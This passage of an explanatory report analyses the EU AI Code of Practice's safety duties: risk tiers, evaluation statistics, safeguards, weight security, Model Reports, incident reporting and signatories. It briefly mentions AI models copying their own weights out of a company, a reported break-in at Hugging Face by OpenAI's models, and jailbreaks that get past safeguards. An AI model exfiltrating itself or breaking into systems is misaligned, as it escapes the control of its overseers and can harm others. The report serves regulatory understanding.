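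A provider may release a model against the evaluators' advice, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how their input informed the decision.

### Where the provider draws the line

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. It uses criteria it set itself in advance, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) notes.

The Code requires these criteria to include systemic risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The company must define the tiers in terms of what the model can do, although it may add other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached, so that the company always has a further tier to monitor. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

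A tier determines which safeguards the company needs before the risk counts as acceptable, so a model that reaches one may still be released. In METR's template, a model reaches the first cyber tier when it can solve 50% of offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then check the identity of customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The second tier uses 40-hour challenges and requires much stricter controls. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

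The template also shows how easily a tier can change. In August 2025, its tier for automated AI research began at machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours, but the November version raised this to 40 hours. METR is not a provider, so its change is not evidence of companies' motives. A Signatory could make the same change without permission, though it would have to record how and why in a changelog and send the new Framework to the AI Office. For harmful manipulation, METR left the tier's definition blank, although the Code requires a measurable one. A measurable threshold is probably harder to set for persuasion than for hacking, where a test can establish whether the model broke in.

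The company must explain how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code gives no formula for adding up the risks and sets no maximum. In one approach that METR mentions, the company sets a tolerance directly, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Under the Code, the company could just as well choose 1% or 20%.

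The company must also include a safety margin to account for the possibilities that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have missed something, and that people may get around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but there is no minimum size.

If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, or foreseeably soon will not be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, such as adding safeguards, restricting access, delaying the release or withdrawing a model already on the market, and then assess the risks again. The same rule applies to further development and use of the model, so the Code can require a company to stop work before the model is released. A company that signs the Code must stop if the risks are unacceptable, but it decides for itself whether they are.

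### An example: three successes in ten runs

Larkfield, an invented company, has a cyber tier in its Framework. A model reaches the tier if its true success rate on a simulated attack on a company network is at least 50%. The true rate is how often the model would succeed over a very large number of runs. If a model reaches the tier, Larkfield must restrict its advanced cyber functions to customers the company has checked. In testing, one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, so the product team proposes to release it without the restriction.

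The 3 of 10 result is real, but the tier and everything Larkfield does with the result are invented. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts.

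The observed rate of 30% is well below 50%, but ten runs are few. Suppose the model's true rate were exactly 50%. If the runs are independent, the chance of three or fewer successes in ten is

P(X ≤ 3) = (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 2^10 = 176 / 1024 ≈ 17%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two and three successes in ten runs, and 1,024 is the number of possible sequences. A model right at the tier would therefore get three or fewer successes about one time in six.

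The exact 95% interval applies this reasoning to every possible true rate. It excludes rates so high that the probability of three or fewer successes would be below 2.5%, and rates so low that the probability of three or more would be below 2.5%. The remaining rates range from about 7% to 65%. Because that range includes 50%, the test cannot show whether the model is below the tier or has reached it.

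A cautious Framework would specify in advance that the tier counts as reached unless the whole interval lies below 50%. With ten runs, the model would then pass only if it succeeded at most once. Under this rule, Larkfield has to apply the restriction now or test further. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs if the model keeps succeeding in 30% of them.

| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Is 50% outside the interval? |
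|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | No |
| 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% | No |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% | Yes, narrowly |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | Yes |

Thirty runs could be enough, but even if the model's true success rate is 30%, it has about a 41% chance of succeeding more than nine times and so not passing the test. With 50 runs, the limit rises to 17 successes, and the same model has about a 78% chance of staying within it. Larkfield should fix the number of runs beforehand. If it checks after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good, it will wrongly clear a dangerous model more often than 95% confidence allows.

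More runs reduce only the error due to chance. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might do better, and a hundred runs at that limit would not reveal it. Larkfield therefore has to consider which attackers its scenarios assume and how many tokens they could use. On the other hand, the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Larkfield can take this into account when it estimates real-world harm, but not when it assigns the tier, which it defined by performance in the simulation.

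The model may also improve. In later tests with a newer version of Mythos Preview, AISI recorded 6 successes in 10 attempts on the same simulation. On its own, the change from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two sets of ten runs with the same true success rate of 50% would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, and the Code's safety margin has to cover this kind of uncertainty.

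Larkfield might therefore require the interval to stay below 40% instead of 50%. If the observed rate were 30%, it would need about 100 runs to show this, which could take up to ten billion tokens at AISI's budget per run. Restricting the cyber functions immediately could well be cheaper, unless the customers who would lose access are worth a lot to the company.

The Code's glossary mentions sufficiently large samples and statistical significance as ways to show that a test is valid, but it does not specify a number of runs or a confidence level. Larkfield might therefore be tempted to write a simpler rule into its Framework that accepts any observed rate below 50% in ten runs. A model with a true rate of 60% would pass that test about one time in six. The AI Office could object that the rule lacks an appropriate safety margin, but it could not cite a number in the Code to support its objection.

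## What must the provider then do, write down and report?

Once a company has assessed its model, it must put the necessary safeguards in place, protect the weights from theft and make particular people responsible for the risk. It must also report to the AI Office when it releases the model and when something goes seriously wrong. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out these duties in Commitments 5 to 10.

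### Safeguards

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples, none of them compulsory. A company can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen the model's inputs and outputs, or give access in stages, starting with customers it has checked. The examples also include quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour, which nobody can yet give for a large language model.

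The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking (using prompts that get around the model's refusals) or by further training the model to remove them, so companies often combine several layers. Suppose the model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100 and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two failures were independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 would get an answer past both. The failures are often linked, however, because a prompt that disguises a request from the model may also disguise the answer from the filter.

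How robust the safeguards need to be also depends on how the provider releases the model. A provider that offers it only through an API can quickly close accounts and change its filters, but it can't do either for copies of the model that people have downloaded.

### Protecting the weights

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying against whom. Commitment 6 requires the company to define a Security Goal that names the attackers its protection must withstand. These must always include outside criminals and insiders. The glossary describes the outside criminals as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled staff, industrial spies and AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company.

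The company must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services. A company with one of the world's best models could hardly claim that no government wants it, but each company decides for itself whether to include these services.

Appendix 4 lists the measures. The company must keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, and review at least every six months which people and programs have access. It must also limit how a thief could get the weights out, for example by capping how fast data can leave. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 810 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

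A company may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies this to the AI Office. It may also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable. The Code calls for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so it is less strict about outside checks here than for model evaluations. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, and it ends when the company publishes or securely deletes the model's weights.

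### Who in the company is responsible

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The Code suggests who should hold each one, and a company that follows these suggestions appropriately can presume that it complies with this Measure.

| Responsibility | Suggested holder |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
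| Owning the risk and managing the response to incidents | The executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring this work | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Under this arrangement, the executive who wants to launch a model is also responsible for its risks and cannot leave them to the safety team. A colleague with no product to launch monitors the work. Both may still answer to the same chief executive, so the separation is weaker than it looks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It provides a checklist and compares the requirements with best practice in other safety-critical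 industries.

The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one can include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The drafters thought existing protection for whistleblowers was insufficient. In their statement on the chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, they recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would allow anonymous reports.

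### The Model Report

The Model Report, required by Commitment 7, is the company's written case for releasing a particular model. It starts with a description of the model, including how the company developed it, what it can do, how people are expected to use it and how its versions differ. The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including which requests it should refuse and what standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* cites OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as signs that developers were already writing such specifications.

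The most important part is the justification for release. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it has used, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Larkfield, the invented company whose model came close to its cyber tier, might argue that only customers it has checked can use the advanced cyber functions. It would then have to state that this argument would fail if a jailbreak opened those functions to everyone.

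The company supports the justification with its risk estimates, its risk modelling and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must compare how risky the model is with safeguards in place to how risky it is when testers have drawn out everything it can do. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for many more. These samples must be random so that the company cannot pick only those that make the model look harmless. It must also add any others that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

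The company must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outsider tested the model, the company must explain how one of the Code's two exceptions applies.

The company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and reports discoveries that could change the risks more generally, such as a much more efficient training method. These discoveries could be the most useful part for the AI Office, because such a method may soon make other companies' models more dangerous too.

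The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also send, without delay, an interim report containing the justification for release and any changes in the wider risk landscape.

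A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This may happen because a condition the company named has occurred, the model has gained new tools, or researchers have found better ways to test it. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a competitor's, can also be enough.

The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for such updates. But if the company makes an update necessary by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe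 or safer for every identified risk. The company must give the AI Office access to each update within five business days of approving it internally.

### Why the provider need not wait for a reply

The Code does not provide for the AI Office to approve a Model Report, so a company that has found the risks acceptable under its own criteria can release the model on the day it sends the report. The AI Office's opinion affects the timetable only if the company wants the 15-day extension, which lets it send the report after the model is on the market.

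By the time the AI Office reads the report and finds a serious gap, millions of people may be using the model. The drafters were worried about the office's capacity, and in July 2025 they supported increasing its safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier.

The report records the company's claims at the time of release, before anyone knows how the release will turn out. If Larkfield writes that unchecked customers cannot reach the cyber functions, the AI Office can later test whether this was true and whether Larkfield had good reason to believe it. Larkfield cannot invent a better justification after an accident. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) describes the duties as a pipeline in which evaluations produce claims about risk, documentation makes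 those claims auditable, and incident reports reveal where the claims fell short.

Reporting to the AI Office works well for accountability, provided the report's claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. It is less convincing as a way to prevent harm. If harm builds up gradually, the AI Office may read the report in time to act, but if the first misuse is a catastrophe, the report will mainly help to establish who was at fault.

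### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 specifies how providers should meet the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

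| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, and only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report. It must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A company that is slow to take these measures can therefore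 postpone its final report for a long time.

The Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this principle with the EU's rules on reporting data breaches but leaves open whether it will hold in practice.

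Which incidents must be reported is less clear. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company whose model weights have been stolen could therefore argue that there is no serious incident until one of the harms listed in the Act occurs. That argument would be weak for a Signatory, which has agreed to the five-day deadline, but it could matter for a company that has not signed. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*), so it does not settle the question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

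### One incident, day by day

Suppose Larkfield has released its model and restricted the advanced cyber functions to customers it has vetted. On Monday 1 March 2027, criminals break into a hospital's network and shut down its patient records. Larkfield's staff read about it in a newspaper on Wednesday. The Code requires Larkfield to follow media reports, but nothing yet connects the attack with its model, so no deadline has started.

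On Thursday 4 March, Larkfield searches its logs and finds that an unchecked customer used a jailbreak to make the model write the code for the break-in. Larkfield doesn't know whether the criminals would have succeeded without the model, but it has reason to suspect that they would have failed.

Larkfield must quickly decide which deadline applies. A hospital may count as critical infrastructure, and if so, a serious and irreversible disruption would require a report by Saturday 6 March. The hospital is restoring its records from backups, so Larkfield considers the disruption reversible. It treats the attack as a cybersecurity breach, which it must report by Tuesday 9 March. The Code counts calendar days, so the weekend does not extend the deadline. If Larkfield were unsure, the Code would allow it to report by Saturday and state what it did not yet know.

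In the first report, Larkfield gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later.

On Thursday 11 March, the hospital tells Larkfield that a patient died because an ambulance had to drive to another town. Under the Code, a company must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved in the incident. The Code does not specify whether a consequence discovered later restarts the ten days. On a cautious reading, Larkfield has only until Sunday 14 March.

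An intermediate report is due by Tuesday 6 April, four weeks after the first. On 20 April, Larkfield finishes closing the jailbreak, assessing the related risks and doing what it can for the hospital. The incident then counts as resolved, and the final report is due by 19 June. That report must explain which inputs and outputs led to the harm and why the safeguards failed, and describe any connected patterns, such as earlier near misses.

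Larkfield must also update its Model Report, because it had said that such a jailbreak would invalidate its justification. It can tighten its filters without waiting for the update, since the incident, not the new filter, makes the update necessary. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

### Who sees what

The most detailed documents stay in the company's files. They include full descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations, the safety mitigations and, as far as the company knows, how the model fits into AI systems. The company must keep them up to date and retain them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It must also be able to show how it made its key decisions, but it doesn't have to assemble this evidence until the AI Office asks. The Commission can formally demand documents under Article 91, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s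 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

Providers send the AI Office their Model Reports, incident reports and unredacted Framework without waiting for a request. The Framework is due within five business days of its internal approval. Incident reports may contain redactions where other EU law requires them.

The public sees much less. A Signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. Some companies publish more about their compliance. OpenAI did so shortly before enforcement began, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

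The Code does not require companies to publish incident reports. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received one from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore could not check whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. They may request only information that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank about weaknesses in its model, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking justifications that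 aren't published.

### Lighter duties for small firms

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in their Model Reports. They can have one member of the supervisory board oversee the risk instead of a committee, and the board can review the arrangements itself instead of relying on internal audit. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with monitoring after release. According to a recital, they may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but they still have to assess and reduce the risks.

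EU law defines small and mid-cap companies by their staff and finances, which are a poor guide to what their models can do. A young laboratory with rich investors, fewer than 250 employees and hardly any sales could qualify as small and still train a model above the compute threshold. The Code partly addresses this by allowing less detail only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". A laboratory that can pay for such a training run would find it hard to justify a less detailed report on grounds of cost.

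## What does signing the Code of Practice change?

Signing the Code of Practice changes how a company shows the Commission that it complies with Article 55. It adds no legal duties, because Article 55 binds the company whether or not it signs. The choice affects what the Commission compares the company's work with, how much the company has to explain, and possibly the size of a fine.

### Three ways to comply

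Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk three options. They can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard comes out, follow the standard once it exists, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must treat it as complying with the law unless they can show otherwise. If a standard required 50 runs for a cyber test and Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, did 50, the Commission could not simply object that 50 was too few. But the presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on testing would not help Larkfield prove that it protects its model weights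 well enough. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the presumption also applies only if the AI Office has found the standard suitable for the duties in question.

As of early October 2026, no such standard appears to exist for general-purpose models. The standards for high-risk AI systems are late too, and the EU cited that delay as one reason for the Digital Omnibus. A standard for models could well take longer, because experts still disagree about how to test for some of the risks. Following an international standard, such as ISO 42001 on how organisations manage AI, does not by itself give a provider the EU's presumption of conformity. The Code's recitals, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, state only that Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground.

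For now, a provider has to choose between the Code and its own method. It is unclear what happens to the Code once there is a harmonised standard. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". This could mean that the first standard ends the Code's role, even if it covers only one of the four duties. It would make more sense for the Code to remain available for the other three.

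### The presumption that the Code does not give

Following the Code does not give companies a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) correctly points out. The Act grants that presumption only for compliance with harmonised standards. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Many descriptions of the Code get its legal effect wrong. For example, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a generally careful commentary by Henry Papadatos, says that companies that follow the Code gain the presumption.

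The Commission could therefore accept that a Signatory had followed every Measure and still find a breach of Article 55. That decision would be somewhat hard to explain, because the Commission has publicly assessed the Code as adequate. A dispute over whether the Signatory followed the Code is much more likely, since so many Measures call only for something "appropriate". Even a real presumption of conformity would not settle that dispute.

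The Code creates no legally binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains, so the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, although Papadatos describes the fines as penalties for violating the Code. A broken commitment can still be evidence against a company. If Larkfield signs the Code and promises to report a theft of its weights within five days, but takes three weeks, it will struggle to argue that it reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

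Article 55(2) refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, but the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve one by implementing act, and the Commission never used that power for this Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, on which the member states sit, also confirmed that the Code is adequate. Presumably Article 55(2) now requires no further approval. In future the Commission will make such assessments alone, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

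### What Signatories gain

On its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises Signatories less administrative work, more legal certainty and more trust than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission will focus on checking whether Signatories adhere to the Code, so they know in advance roughly what the AI Office will ask about. The Commission may also count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

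This certainty helps because the Act leaves so much open to interpretation. Christoph Winter, the general editor of a new legal commentary on the Act's general-purpose AI provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A Signatory can at least point to a text that the Commission has endorsed.

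Signatories also have a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works towards a coherent application of the Code. This may be one of the more valuable benefits of signing, because members can discuss what an "appropriate" safety margin is with the officials who will later judge theirs, while other companies have to find out from the officials' decisions. The Taskforce also gives the regulated companies a regular channel for arguing that they can do less and still comply.

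In return, a Signatory gives up some room for legal argument. The recitals of the Safety and Security chapter commit it to reading every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and together with any guidance from the AI Office, so it has agreed not to exploit loopholes in the wording. Under the recitals, a more efficient method should also count as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it achieves equal or better safety.

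### How the Code came about

The Commission did not write the Code itself. Under Article 56 of the Act, codes should take account of all interested parties, including people affected by AI. The article also allowed the Commission to set common rules through an implementing act if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025 (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). Those rules would have applied to every provider, so even companies that disliked the drafts had a reason to keep negotiating.

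Drafting of the Code began in September 2024. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the announcement reposted in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The participants met in plenary sessions and in four working groups, three of which produced the Safety and Security chapter under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six vice-chairs. The experts published three drafts for comment. The final version was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the deadline in Article 56. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* attributes the delay to substantive disagreements between stakeholders.

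The Code weakened most clearly between drafts on discrimination. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyber offence and weapons. By the third draft, it was on a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested. The final text also leaves it off the compulsory list.

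Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in spring 2025 that the largest AI companies had shaped the Code through privileged access. They complained mainly that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to crowded plenaries and written comments. Pressure also came from outside the process. Papadatos mentions objections from the US government and a letter in which 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models.

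The companies certainly influenced the Code, but it appears stricter than one they would have written for themselves. According to AI Frontiers, no company's safety framework at the time covered all four of the risks that the Code makes compulsory. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. The Code's rules on outside evaluators and risk estimates also went beyond usual practice, and the chief executives did not get the pause they wanted. The Code is lenient mostly in letting companies decide how much risk to accept. Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator sets a maximum of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying). He concedes that comparable limits are hard to set for AI while the methods for measuring its risks are so immature, so this leniency may not be the result of lobbying.

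In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs and vice-chairs describe the chapter as the outcome of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but still consider it the best framework of its kind in the world. One such constraint is that the Code can only explain duties already in the Act. The drafters therefore could not extend it to models that a company uses solely for its own research, even though loss of control could begin with such a model. The statement does not list the individual trade-offs, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which passages the drafters dropped for legal reasons and which they gave up to keep companies' support.

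Other participants were happier. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final text reflects most of the organisation's recommendations. Its satisfaction alone does not show whether those recommendations made the Code stricter or looser. Campaigners might take it as support for their complaint because large technology companies founded the non-profit, but the organisation also has members from civil society.

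The drafters recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027, and making emergency updates in very rare cases.

### Who has signed

The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and did not explain why the number had fallen. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model in the systemic-risk class, so only the chapters on transparency and copyright matter for them.

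xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright part of the Code overreach. For Article 55, it is in the same position as Google or OpenAI. It has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, and that this overreach would hold back AI in Europe. A Commission spokesperson replied that providers who do not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and may face more scrutiny from the AI Office. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta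 had still not signed as of 30 July 2026. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. All three companies have released open-weight models, which raise separate difficulties under the Code.

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 55 does not expressly require outside evaluators, a report within two days or a board committee for systemic risk. The Commission would answer that the Code cannot exceed the Act's broad duties because it is voluntary and describes only one way of meeting them. That is legally correct, but if the AI Office judges every provider against the Code, companies that never signed it will in practice have to follow its details.

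Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker. The Code is vague in places, but Article 55 is vaguer, and a company that refuses the Code has only Article 55 to follow. Meta may have meant a different risk, which is that a detailed commitment gives the Commission more grounds to fault a company than a general duty does. That would be a rational reason not to sign, though not one a company would want to give publicly.

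### What a company outside the Code must show

A company that does not sign the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods meet each of the four duties in Article 55. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code and explains why any differences do not matter. The Commission also warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how these companies work.

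Suppose Larkfield refuses to sign because it objects to outside evaluators. It could still adopt nearly all of the other Measures and document them as a signatory would, so its gap analysis would be short. It could argue that outsiders are unnecessary because its own testers are skilled and independent enough of the product team. The AI Office might reply that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes independent testing. If neither side gave way, the Court of Justice would eventually have to decide what Article 55 requires.

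Larkfield could also invent a completely different method. This would be legal, but expensive and risky. Its lawyers and engineers would have to justify every choice that the Code makes for Signatories, and they could not be sure that the result was acceptable until the Commission had reviewed it. A company would probably do this only if it strongly objected to the Code as a whole or expected the Commission not to review its method closely.

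The public is also guaranteed less information when a company does not sign, because Article 55 does not require the limited summaries that Signatories agree to publish under the Code. A non-signatory may be doing everything in the Code or hardly anything, and the AI Act requires it to tell only the authorities.

### How OpenAI fits its practice to the Code

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) came out on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start imposing fines. It presents compliance mainly as a continuation of what the company already did, such as testing models before release, publishing system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safeguards) and working with the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. It does not go through the Code Measure by Measure.

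OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and the document that California's frontier AI law requires. OpenAI still keeps its Preparedness Framework, the policy on severe risks it has had since 2023, and uses the newer document to adapt the relevant parts to the requirements of the EU and California laws.

| The Code requires | OpenAI's version |
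|---|---|
| Systemic risk tiers for four risks | Three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and for loss of control |
| A safety margin | OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out |
| A Model Report, with updates | A report for each covered model, and a decision every six months on whether to update it |
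| Oversight of systemic risk at board level | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider in the EU |
| A yearly review of the Framework | A review at least every 12 months, with a plan to correct any breaches of the Code |

Most of this fits well, because the Code's drafters built on the kind of framework that companies like OpenAI already used. The fit is worst for harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk too, but OpenAI has none and describes its approach as "exploratory". It estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That may well be true, since a campaign's effect depends on who runs it and whom it reaches. But the Code requires both, so a Signatory must still do the assessment even if OpenAI is right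 about monitoring.

OpenAI's public summary has a similar gap on outside testing. The Code normally requires such testing, but OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. OpenAI does work with outside testers, and the full Framework it must send to the AI Office may contain a firmer commitment.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is also distinctly American. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. These figures resemble those in California's law. The EU's definition has no such figures, but it includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, which are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI currently lists only the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Its open search for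 other risks has not added any, at least in the version the public can read.

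## How do providers of open-weight models fare?

The AI Act exempts providers from some duties if they release a model openly, but a provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. Several of these duties are hard to meet for a published model because they depend on the provider still being able to monitor and change it after release.

### The exemption for free and open-source models

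Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and inform companies that want to build on the model. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there to deal with the AI Office. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) waive these duties for models under a free and open-source licence. The provider still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training content because, according to the European Commission's guidelines, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider respected copyright.

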